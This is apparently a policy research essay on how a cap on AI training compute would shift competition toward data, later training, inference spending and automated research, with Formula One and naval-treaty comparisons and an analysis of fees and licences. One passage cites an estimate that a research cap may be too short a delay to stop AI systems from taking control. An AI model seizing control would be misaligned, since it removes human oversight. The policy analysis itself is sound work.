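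Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly sorted well-known improvements into those that work at any size and those that need large runs. Three of the first kind, tested together on a small model, gave the same gain as 3.5 times as much compute. For the Transformer, which is of the second kind, published estimates are 10 to 50 times as much compute at large scale. Multi-query attention, a way to save memory, brought little benefit in 2019 tests on small models but became important once models had grown. Josephson tested only one small model and measured only how well it predicted text, so the classification rests partly on judgement.

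DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can do with methods that need scale. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better H100s for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek used less precise arithmetic, a more compact form of attention and a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Josephson classes the most effective of these methods as working best at large scale. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at 40% utilisation the run took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the 10^26 ceiling. "Large scale" can therefore begin well below the ceiling, and a newcomer training at the ceiling could use all of these methods.

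Finding such methods is harder than using them, because a developer has to test them in large runs. Tom Davidson, a researcher cited by Josephson, objects that good researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations train at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. After a tenfold fall in chip prices, many more developers could afford experiments of that size, or could test an idea in a full capped run for $19 million. This wider access to experiments is the main reason to expect cheaper chips to favour followers in developing algorithms.

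Copying is also much cheaper than discovery. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability halves every two months. At that rate, matching today's $190 million run a year from now would take $3.2 million of compute, even at current chip prices. The estimate is for how fast others can reach a level that someone has already reached, so it should not be used to predict how fast the leader can improve at the ceiling.

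### Data and later training

Better data may be the most productive uncapped input. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that the changes in their design could explain such a large gain and suspects that data explains most of it. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, write artificial examples aimed at particular skills and build practice environments in which models attempt tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data is a more likely explanation than methods that need scale.

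Rivals can copy some of this by training on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Private records, such as what millions of customers asked and which answers they rejected, are harder to copy. Cheaper chips lower the cost of artificial data for everyone, but the leader collects more records because it serves more customers.

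A ceiling could also give an advantage to companies that already own larger models. If existing models above the ceiling stay legal, as Scher and colleagues propose, a company that trained a model at 10^27 FLOP before the rule took effect could use that model's answers to train its capped ones. A newcomer could not train a model that large, so it would have to buy answers from an owner, who could refuse to sell. Nobody would have this advantage under the 2023 draft treaty, which bans the use of models above the ceiling.

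Later training can improve a model as much as exceeding the compute ceiling would. Epoch AI has collected estimates that individual techniques applied after pre-training give gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute, and that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about ten times more on science and mathematics tests. A prohibited run of 10^27 FLOP would use ten times the compute of the capped run. These figures are for particular techniques and tests, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

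If the rule counts only pre-training, a leader could legally put 10^27 FLOP into later training, which would cost $1.9 billion at 40% utilisation. Much of that training would be reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20%, which would raise the cost to between $3.8 billion and $15 billion. After the tenfold price fall, it would be $380 million to $1.5 billion, still more than most of the 45 contestants could afford. Rivals could copy the methods much sooner than they could match the budget. Whether the rule counts later training therefore matters more to the forecast than doubling or halving the ceiling.

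### Computation at use and repeated runs

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compares test scores with the cost of running the tests from April 2024 to November 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per test. The share was much smaller in software engineering and competition mathematics, possibly because those skills gained more from reinforcement learning. These are correlations, so they don't prove that higher spending caused the gains.

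The same data show why followers can easily match this advantage at a given level of performance but struggle to match it at the top. The price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on one reasoning test. A follower can buy last year's performance cheaply, but the leader can keep paying for more. Under a ceiling, a company with a large stock of chips would have few better uses for them than running models. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

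The ceiling limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs, so a leader could train several models with different data or settings and release only the best. The largest known data centre could complete about 190 capped runs a year. If the quality of runs followed a normal distribution, the best of ten would be 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 100 would be 2.5 above it, so the first ten runs would add more than the next 90. Ten runs cost $1.9 billion today but would cost $190 million after the price fall, so followers could then afford the runs that help most.

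Repeated runs may be more useful for testing research ideas than for hoping that one run turns out better than the rest. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 told an interviewer that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large runs. Under a ceiling, a developer can test an idea at the size of the final product. It could also train separate models for law, medicine and programming and send each question to the right one. No leading developer has had to try this, so we can only guess how well ten specialist models would substitute for one model trained with ten times the compute.

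### Automated research and the people it might replace

Automated research is the most likely route to a decisive improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share-sale documents to mean that its core plan is to build AI systems that improve their successors, and that it would lose to rivals without them. Companies have reasons to tell investors such things, but spending supports the claim. Epoch AI reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month in October 2026. Output has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

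Whether this could break a tie depends on the returns to research, which analysts measure by how much efficiency rises when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency also doubles, the returns are 1. Automated researchers improve themselves faster and faster if the returns are above 1, and more and more slowly if they are below 1. Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

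An Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho finds that estimates of the returns to software research err in both directions. Many assume that software improves only threefold a year, and raising this to tenfold would increase the estimated returns several times over. But they also credit research with gains that came from training larger models, and a ceiling would remove those gains. Ho expects shortages of compute to hold progress back but still gives about a 15% chance that software improves by a factor of 100,000 in a single year after AI takes over AI research. He doesn't assume a ceiling, which should lower that chance. Even a much smaller chance would be a large part of the reason to invest, since breaking a tie among 45 contestants is worth $9.8 billion.

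Rivals can rent research agents as long as the leader sells them. If agents did half the work of the $70 million team assumed earlier and cost little to run, entry after the price fall would cost $184 million instead of $219 million, and 54 contestants would enter instead of 45. A leader that kept its best agents private would prevent this and could also run more of them as chips got cheaper. The leader's choice to sell or withhold its best agents could therefore affect the field as much as several years of falling chip prices.

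Skilled people remain scarce until agents can replace them. With 45 contestants, each would spend $109 million on uncapped inputs, enough to pay about 310 researchers at $350,000 a year. With five, each would spend $800 million, enough for about 2,300. Staff who move between companies take methods with them, so a leader that hires fastest can still lose its advantage as people leave. Chip prices don't affect salaries directly, but when the capped run becomes ten times cheaper, the $70 million team grows from 18% to 32% of the cost of entry.

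### Distribution, secrecy and lobbying

Some spending helps a developer win without making its model better. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that open models catch up so quickly that companies must keep improving their own or compete on services, such as connecting the model to software that customers already use. These connections and customers' habits take years to build, and they matter more when models are alike. Cheaper chips make it easier to give away a basic service, which most helps a company that already has many customers.

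Secrecy costs little and can be very valuable to the winner. In the earlier example, if an open-weight model ends the winner's income, each month of delay in its arrival is worth $417 million to the winner, but only about $9 million to one of 45 equal contestants before the winner is known. A likely winner therefore has far more reason to hide its methods than a newcomer, which may gain more by publishing and attracting staff. Secrecy may also raise everyone's spending. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2012), in *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests*, found that contestants always spend less when they can see each other's long-term investments before choosing their short-term effort.

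Lobbying can raise rivals' costs directly. Suppose the leader persuades a government to require a licence that costs each newcomer $100 million, and the leader already meets the conditions. If a training run at the compute ceiling costs $19 million, the field shrinks from 45 companies to 31, and the leader's expected winnings rise by $100 million. The remaining newcomers gain almost nothing, because the licence costs them about as much as they gain from having fewer rivals. There may also be good safety reasons for such a rule, so a forecaster can't infer a company's motive from its support for one. A leader could gain more from a change in definitions, such as not counting later training towards the ceiling, than from any licence fee.

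Lobbying can also draw effort away from research. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, allowing lobbying makes the contest less even if the stronger player is also somewhat better at lobbying. Both players then put less into productive work, even though their total spending rises. Both might prefer a ban on lobbying, but each would gain by breaking an agreement not to lobby if lobbying were cheap enough.

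### Distinct strengths in a crowded field

Equal training runs may not produce interchangeable models, since evidence from the current market suggests that performance can converge while differences remain. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding doesn't come only from the same companies releasing more models.

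Raman and colleagues then adjusted for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty to see what each developer was relatively good at. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed either above or below expectation in every quarter. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, while OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different group. The differences shrank later in the period but didn't disappear.

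Developers also tended to improve more in categories where they were further behind the leader. Each additional ten points of deficit was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement in the next release. This pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure, and it remained after adjusting for overall strength. A lead in one skill therefore tends to shrink over a few releases unless the leader has a lasting reason to be better at it.

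In their theory, developers that turn money into skills in the same way end up with similar models, while those with different cost advantages can specialise. A training-compute ceiling would remove one difference between developers, which would tend to make their models more alike, but it would leave differences in data, staff and customers. The votes measure what people prefer in ordinary conversations, so they may miss gaps between models on long or dangerous tasks. No ceiling was in force, so the results show only that crowding and specialisation can coexist.

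Customers already spread their use across several developers. On OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If the prize is split between markets, a decisive improvement in one of them is worth less. With two separate $5 billion markets and the 45 contestants divided between them, breaking the tie in one is worth about $4.8 billion, instead of $9.8 billion in a single market. Specialisation therefore weakens the case for long shots, unless they could yield an improvement general enough to win both markets.

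### Signs that effort has moved

The clearest sign would be research budgets that keep growing while spending on final training runs does not. Total compute spending now rises about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, and frontier training costs rise at a similar rate. Under a ceiling, research budgets should start to outgrow spending on final training runs within a budget cycle or two.

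The share of research computing that goes to final runs can fall just because chips get cheaper. Suppose a developer spends $190 million on its capped run and $650 million on other research computing, as MiniMax's proportions would imply. If chips become ten times cheaper and the developer keeps spending $650 million on other research computing, the final run's share falls from 22.6% to 2.8%. The developer would get ten times as many experiments without having decided to compete harder. A rise in the $650 million would be stronger evidence of such a decision, especially if rivals increased their own spending soon afterwards.

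Several public sources could show such a change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives data on how much computing power five leading developers have, and OpenAI's plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 is one starting point. Epoch AI also archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings every day. If a company's postings for data specialists or sales staff rose relative to those for engineers who run large clusters, that would show which uncapped input it favours. Even without a ceiling, spending on research agents is already rising so fast that only a change in its growth rate would be very informative.

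A leader's releases also give clues about where it is looking for an advantage. Several new models built on one base model suggest that later training has become the main source of improvement. If prices per token fall but the cost per completed task rises, the developer is probably using more computation for each answer. A leader that stops describing its methods, or delays selling its best research agents, probably believes it has found something its rivals could copy.

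## Checking the forecast against ceilings in motor racing and naval treaties

Three of the forecast's predictions don't depend on the size of the prize or the price of chips: under a ceiling, contestants will put more effort into uncapped inputs, they will become more evenly matched, and whoever runs the ceiling will have to keep rewriting it. Two contests outside AI offer a partial test, since Formula One has limited its teams' computing for more than a decade and the leading navies of the 1920s limited the size of their warships.

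### How Formula One counted computation

A racing car's speed depends heavily on how air flows around it, so teams study the airflow with scale models in wind tunnels and with computer simulations. By 2008 some teams had large computers for the simulations, with 4,096 processor cores at Renault and 2,048 at BMW Sauber, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Leads Formula 1 Supercomputer Championship*. The teams later agreed among themselves to limit both kinds of testing. The sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), then wrote tighter limits into its own rules, according to Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014*.

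| Rules | Limit on simulation | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Teams' agreement | 40 teraflops | Peak operations |
| 2014 | 30 teraflops | Peak operations |
| 2015 | 25 teraflops | Peak operations |
| 2018 | 10 million units (25 teraflops on older machines) | Cores × clock speed × hours |
| 2021 to 2026 | 6 million units and 2,000 car shapes | Cores × clock speed × hours |

A teraflop here means a trillion operations a second, averaged over eight weeks. The limit in the FIA's *2015 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2014) therefore came to 1.2 × 10^20 operations every eight weeks, which made it a compute ceiling in the same sense as those in the AI proposals. A team could use the full amount only if it gave up all its wind tunnel time, because each teraflop it used reduced its weekly allowance of 25 hours by one hour.

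### Getting more from the same allowance

The FIA counted the operations a chip could perform in theory, not the ones it actually performed. High Power Media's *CFD*, an engineer's article from the period, explains how teams could exploit this. If a manufacturer alters a chip so that its theoretical peak falls by 25% but its real speed in airflow simulations falls by only 5%, a team can run a third more chips and get 27% more work from the same allowance. The chipmaker AMD created a custom chip of this kind around 2012, according to a Mercedes engineer quoted in an AMD case study. The FIA also wrote an exception for particular Intel chips into its rules, which let a team count them at half their peak if it could prove it wasn't using one of their features.

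Teams also tuned their software and searched old simulations for anything they had missed. They mostly stopped simulating turbulence as it changes over time and stopped using computers to search for better shapes, because both used too much of the allowance. High Power Media adds that the limit didn't save money, because teams threw away good computers to buy ones that suited the rule.

The FIA's *2018 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2017) changed the unit used to limit teams' simulation computing. The new count multiplied processor cores by clock speed and hours, and it ignored how much a chip did in each clock cycle. A team whose chips could perform eight operations per cycle got 2.4 times as many cycles as under the old count. The FIA had replaced a limit on operations with something closer to a limit on chip time, so the effective ceiling on simulation rose as chips did more per cycle.

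Teams then looked for chips that did more work per cycle. Mercedes told AMD that new processors made its simulations 20% faster than a system three and a half years old, a gain of about 5% a year. AI chips' performance per dollar has been growing much faster, at 49% a year, though the two rates measure different things and the 20% figure comes from a supplier's marketing.

Teams put some of the effort into work that the rules didn't cover. The Haas team worked with Ferrari before joining in 2016, while it was still exempt from the testing limits. According to Motorsport Week, the stewards found that neither team had broken the rules but recommended extending them to future applicants. *F1 teams given extra simulation time for 2021 regulations* (Medland, 2018) reports that the FIA itself created another gap by allowing unrestricted simulation of cars designed for a coming change in the rules.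 Before the next big change, it instead banned such work until January 2025, according to *FIA formalises ban on 2026 F1 aero testing* (Cooper, 2023).

The FIA's *2021 Formula 1 Sporting Regulations* (2021) separated simulation from wind tunnel time and limited the number of new car shapes a team could simulate. They also set a minimum clock speed. Without that minimum, a team could have slowed its chips to save allowance while losing little real speed, because simulations often wait for data from memory.

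In its *2026 Formula 1* (2026) regulations, the FIA keeps the 2021 limits but promises to allow graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, from 2028, which will require yet another way of counting computing. The limit on computing still covers only the part of a simulation that solves the airflow equations, so as written it leaves out the computing a team uses to train an AI model on its past results. An AI ceiling might similarly leave out later training.

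### Handicaps and the gap between teams

Since 2021 a team's allowance has depended on its place in the constructors' championship. In 2021 the leading team got 90% of the standard amount and the tenth got 112.5%. From 2022 the FIA widened the range to 70% to 115%, so the last team gets 64% more than the first. The FIA recalculates the percentages twice a year. RacingNews365's *McLaren face initial setback in 2026 F1 development race* reported that McLaren started 2026 with the smallest allowance because of its success in 2025.

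Equal computing did not produce equal results. Mercedes won the constructors' championship every year from 2014, when the FIA's limit began, to 2021. The usual explanation is its engine, since new engine rules also took effect in 2014 and the computing limit didn't cover engines. Even the handicap didn't prevent dominance at first, as Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 with the smallest allowance. McLaren, which had finished ninth in 2017, then won the 2024 and 2025 championships.

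McLaren's rise may mean that the gap has narrowed, but championships are a crude measure, and the compute limit alone can't be credited with any narrowing because other rules changed at about the same time. The sport limited total spending to $145 million per team in 2021, falling to $135 million by 2023, and new car designs followed in 2022. Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices* describes the spending and testing limits as parts of one effort to help smaller teams.

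The spending limit was probably more important. At a clock speed of 3 gigahertz, the standard allowance is about 12 million core-hours a year, which costs $1.2 million at an assumed 10 cents per core-hour. That is less than 1% of the 2023 spending limit. Computing is such a small part of the budget that making it cheaper does almost nothing to help a poor team.

### The fee for joining

Formula One teams share the sport's prize money, so a new team reduces what the others get. The ordinary championship fee, which in 2018 was about $516,000 plus a charge for each point scored the year before, does little to discourage entry. But a new team must also compensate the existing teams for their lost share. The commercial agreement for 2021 to 2025 set this payment at $200 million, to be split among ten teams. Press reports put the payment for Cadillac, which joined in 2026, at $450 million, or $45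 million for each existing team.

In the AI example, a 26th contestant would cost each of the other 25 about $15.4 million in expected winnings. Compensating them all would take about $385 million, which is everything the newcomer could expect to win. In general, when another contestant joins, the existing n contestants lose a total of V/(n + 1), which equals the newcomer's expected share of the prize. Nobody would pay that much to enter a contest for a single fixed prize. A new racing team can afford a large fee because it pays once, shares in the prize money every year, earns money from sponsors and can later be sold. It also starts with the largest testing allowance.

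### Battleships and cruisers

Before 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships. The treaty they signed in Washington with France and Italy limited the size of each ship and the total tonnage each navy could have. The limits below come from HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

| | Total for battleships (tons) | Total for aircraft carriers (tons) |
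|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. With a few exceptions, it also banned starting construction of any for ten years. It restricted the rebuilding of old battleships, mostly to protection against aircraft and submarines. Britain kept the *Hood*, which exceeded the new limit at 41,200 tons, much as a developer might keep a model trained before a ceiling took effect. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of existing and planned ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

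The treaty limited smaller warships such as cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but let each navy build as many as it liked. Cruisers are therefore the closest naval equivalent to capped training runs, whose number is also unlimited. All five navies built cruisers at or near the limit. According to Arms Control Wonk, the treaty only redirected the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, considers such redirection typical of arms control.

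Designers also tried to get more fighting power from each ton. Britain's two new battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, carried all nine of their main guns in front of the bridge, so heavy armour had to cover less of the hull's length. Cruiser designers saved weight on hulls and armour to leave more for guns and engines.

A conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers in 1927. The London treaty of April 1930 succeeded, capping total heavy cruiser tonnage at 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. France and Italy did not accept such totals. The treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). A third treaty, in 1936, lowered the limit for a new cruiser to 8,000 tons and let its members exceed the limits if an outsider did (Naval Gazing, 2019). Japan had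 already withdrawn from the system, and the limits soon collapsed.

### What happened to naval spending

American naval spending fell from about $2 billion in the 1919 fiscal year to about $330 million in 1923, but about four-fifths of that fall came before the treaty conference, mostly because the war had ended. Spending was already down to about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year, which ended months before the conference opened. After 1923, it stayed below $400 million for the rest of the decade.

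The later cuts had other causes too. According to a U.S. Navy history, a recession had made military spending unpopular in the United States, and DesRosiers (1966) found that Britain was already proposing naval cuts in 1921. *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) attributes both the lower spending and the treaties to a reaction against the cost of armaments. If that is right, a forecaster who credited the treaty with the whole fall in spending would overstate its effect.

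Naval Gazing (2018) argues instead that the treaty stopped a new arms race and saved money. Scrapping half-built battleships must have saved something, and each government would have found it harder to stop without an agreement. The treaty probably explains part of the fall from $650 million to $330 million and may also have prevented a rise. Cruisers did not absorb all the savings, since American spending never returned to its 1921 level during the 1920s. Even after 1930, the United States was slow to build all the cruisers it was allowed. A government that doesn't want to spend more may not move its savings to uncapped inputs.

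### The predictions and the outcomes

| Prediction | Formula One | Navies |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves to uncapped inputs | Yes, to special chips, software and engines | Yes, to cruisers, submarines and lighter designs |
| The field draws level | In computing, but not in results for many years | Only where the treaty set equal totals: Britain with the United States, and France with Italy |
| Rule-makers must rewrite the rules | In 2015, 2018 and 2021, with another change due in 2028 | In 1930 and 1936, before the limits collapsed |

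The prediction about levelling held up worst. It always applied most strongly to the capped input itself, and Formula One suggests that an advantage in other areas can last much longer than the four to seven months assumed for AI methods. But engines take years to develop, and rivals can't copy them by studying their output. The naval totals could not test this prediction because they were meant to fix each navy's rank.

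In both cases the rule-makers eventually added a limit on quantity. The FIA limited the number of car shapes seven years after its first computing limit, and the naval powers limited total cruiser tonnage eight years after their first limit. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the number of capped runs. On the central trend, a capped run becomes ten times cheaper in 5.8 years, so a forecast covering that period should allow for a change in the rule.

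### Where the comparison fails

Entry was restricted in both contests. Formula One decides which teams may join, and only a few countries could build battleships. The signatories of the Washington treaty also agreed not to transfer warships to other navies. The two cases therefore provide no evidence on whether cheaper hardware would increase the number of AI contestants from 25 to 45.

Formula One's prizes also recur, which makes its limits easier to enforce. A team that exceeds its allowance loses at least ten times the excess from a later period. If the limit is 320 wind tunnel runs, a team that makes 325 may make at most 270 in that later period. Such a penalty would mean little to an AI developer that expected one decisive win to end the contest. Navies had no annual championship, but they competed for decades and could respond to a rival's new ship by building their own.

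Inspectors can check a Formula One team's computers, and each team must keep detailed records of its simulations for two years. The naval treaty relied on governments to report the size of new ships and had no inspectors, though outsiders could see and photograph the ships. Even so, several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more. A training run is much easier to hide than a cruiser, since the same chips can serve customers one week and train a prohibited model the next.

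## Deciding whether to hold, move or charge for the ceiling

Formula One and the naval powers repeatedly changed their limits, and an authority that sets a training-compute ceiling would have to decide whether to do the same as chips got cheaper. Suppose the price of a training run at the ceiling has fallen from $190 million to $19 million. The authority can hold the ceiling at 10^26 FLOP, lower it, raise it, charge a fee for each run, or license a fixed number of developers. The table compares these options for this example, assuming equal contestants, a $10 billion prize and $200 million of other entry costs.

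| Option | Contestants | FLOP in all capped runs | Spent on runs and other entry costs | Paid to the government | Left with contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at 10^26 | 45 | 4.5 × 10^27 | $9.86 billion | 0 | $0.14 billion |
| Lower to 10^25 | 49 | 4.9 × 10^26 | $9.89 billion | 0 | $0.11 billion |
| Raise to 10^27 | 25 | 2.5 × 10^28 | $9.75 billion | 0 | $0.25 billion |
| Hold, with a fee of $171 million per run | 25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | $5.48 billion | $4.28 billion | $0.25 billion |
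| Hold, with 25 free licences | 25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | $5.48 billion | 0 | $4.53 billion |

### Holding or lowering

Holding the ceiling is the simplest choice. No run gets larger, but the field grows from 25 to 45, and better algorithms still make each run more productive.

An authority may want to lower the ceiling to compensate for better algorithms. If it cuts the limit tenfold at the original chip price, a run at the ceiling costs $19 million instead of $190 million, and the number of contestants rises to 45, as it would if chips became ten times cheaper. Each contestant has a tenth of the computation, which limits capability, and the total computation across all capped runs falls by 82%.

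In practice, both changes would happen together. If better methods double the value of each operation every eight months, the authority has to cut the ceiling tenfold over 2.2 years to cancel the improvement. Chips become 2.4 times cheaper in that time. The field would grow to 48 with the cut and to 35 without it.

Lowering the ceiling attracts few newcomers once runs are cheap. After the fall in hardware prices, it adds only four contestants, because other expenses make up almost all of the cost of entry. A lower ceiling may also make leadership less valuable. If it halved that value, the number of contestants would fall to 24.

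### Raising

If the authority raises the ceiling as fast as prices fall, a capped run always costs $190 million and the field stays at 25, but the authority gives up the fixed limit on capability. On the central price trend, the ceiling would rise by 49% a year, much slower than the fivefold yearly growth without a ceiling, and would reach 10^27 FLOP after 5.8 years.

The number of contestants stays at 25 only if larger training runs don't make leadership more valuable. If models trained with 10^27 FLOP doubled the prize to $20 billion, 51 contestants would enter.

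Raising the ceiling is also hard to reverse. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody can yet verify that every copy has been deleted. If an authority raises the ceiling too far and someone trains a dangerous model, lowering the ceiling again won't remove the model.

### Charging a fee

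A fee of $171 million equals what each contestant saved on chips, so entry again costs $390 million and 25 contestants take part, but $4.3 billion of their spending becomes public revenue instead of paying for duplicated work. Any fee from about $166 million to $181 million would also keep the field at 25. The fee has to rise as chips get cheaper, up to about $190 million if they become free. Charging $171 million from the first day, before chips got cheaper, would reduce the field to 17.

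The fee should apply to each run, so that ten capped runs by one developer would again cost $1.9 billion.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI taxes can fund regulators as well as discourage harmful activity. They also warn about leakage, in which the taxed activity moves elsewhere. If one country charged $171 million for a training run and its neighbour charged nothing, developers would have an obvious reason to train in the neighbouring country, so treaty members would need a common fee. Even then, the fee would hardly deter a government that collected it on its own training runs, since the government would be paying itself.

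A flat fee also favours established developers. In the earlier example with five established developers and 30 newcomers, the fee removes 20 newcomers. Each established developer's expected winnings rise from $667 million to $1.2 billion, a gain of about $362 million after paying the fee. Sacks objected to the 10^25 threshold because it favours large developers in this way, which a fee does by design.

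Fees can also change how contestants compete. In Whitmeyer's *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021), contestants take risks over time and then pay to submit their results. There is always some positive fee that raises the expected performance of the best entry. The organizers of a film award would want this effect, but an authority trying to slow the leader would not. Whitmeyer's contestants pay after seeing their results, so the finding applies more directly to a charge on releasing a model than to a charge on training one.

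### Issuing licences

Issuing 25 licences saves the same resources as charging the fee. If the authority gives the licences away, each holder expects to win $400 million and spends $219 million, which leaves a gain of $181 million. The 25 licences are worth $4.5 billion in total, so firms would lobby to get them. In the worst case, spending on lobbying would use up everything the licences saved. An auction would avoid most of that waste and could raise up to $4.5 billion, slightly more than the fee would.

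The choice between a fee and licences depends partly on how well the authority knows the size of the prize. If the prize turned out to be $20 billion, 51 developers would pay the $171 million fee, while licences would still limit the number to 25. If it were $5 billion, only 12 would pay the fee, but 22 would take up licences.

The authority could also limit how many runs each developer may make. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies players who pay for each random draw and submit their best one. Competition uses up the whole gain from winning when draws are unlimited, but players keep some of it when draws are limited. If a draw stands for a capped run, limiting runs would reduce spending among a fixed number of developers, but the profits this protected would attract newcomers unless the authority also restricted entry.

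### When uncapped inputs matter

These results all change if developers can gain an advantage by spending more on research or data. The next table uses the elasticity b from the two-input contest, where b is 0 if such spending does not affect the chance of winning.

| Option after the price fall | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at 10^26 | 45 | 23 | 6 |
| Lower to 10^25 | 49 | 25 | 7 |
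| Raise to 10^27 | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| Fee of $171 million | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| 25 licences | 25 | 23 | 6 |

With b at 0.5, only 23 developers want to enter, so issuing 25 licences would exclude nobody. The authority would have to issue 13 to match the effect of the fee, which would now raise $2.2 billion. The fee reduces total spending on uncapped inputs only from $4.8 billion to $4.6 billion, but each remaining developer spends $355 million instead of $208 million. Fewer, larger research programmes may well find major improvements sooner.

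When b is 1, chip prices, fees and licences hardly affect the number of contestants, so an authority should pay more attention to the uncapped inputs. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay runaway improvement of AI by AI by about a year. They think that delay is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

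### Why some proposals start at 10^24 FLOP

The ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose is a hundred times lower than the one in the example. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. It proposes limiting FLOP instead because developers can calculate that in advance.

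Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would need. Researchers can predict how compute improves a model's prediction of text, but they can't reliably predict which practical abilities will result, and their predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls setting the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP a gamble that this is too little compute to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake.

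Algorithmic progress is another reason for caution. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP now. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, though the highest estimate measures how fast others match an ability that already exists.

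Limits on research are meant to keep the ceiling effective. Scher and colleagues would allow only approved methods in monitored runs. They calculate that without research limits, the size of chip cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink threefold every year. Such limits are an alternative to repeatedly lowering the ceiling and don't make entry cheaper, but they require governments to supervise researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

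Falling chip prices would have almost no effect at a ceiling of 10^24. A capped run already costs only $1.9 million, so the example supports 49 contestants at today's prices and 50 with free hardware. The prize would probably be much smaller, though, because research limits would leave contestants few ways to get ahead.

One reader of MIRI's post noted that a limit of 10^24 FLOP could meet political resistance because it is well below existing legal thresholds, which are 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California's SB 53. Another argued that if superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day, no government could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on such a limit. MIRI agrees that larger runs are easier to monitor but gave this little weight in choosing its limit.

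### Conditions for relaxing the limit

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last for decades. Their possible conditions for ending it include several years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a compute ceiling and treats relaxation as a series of gradual increases. None of the weapons and environmental treaties Finke surveyed names a specific achievement that would end the agreement. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies can prepare to expand once it arrives. The absence of AI accidents is weak evidence of safety because it reflects the restricted models in use, not the larger ones that would follow.

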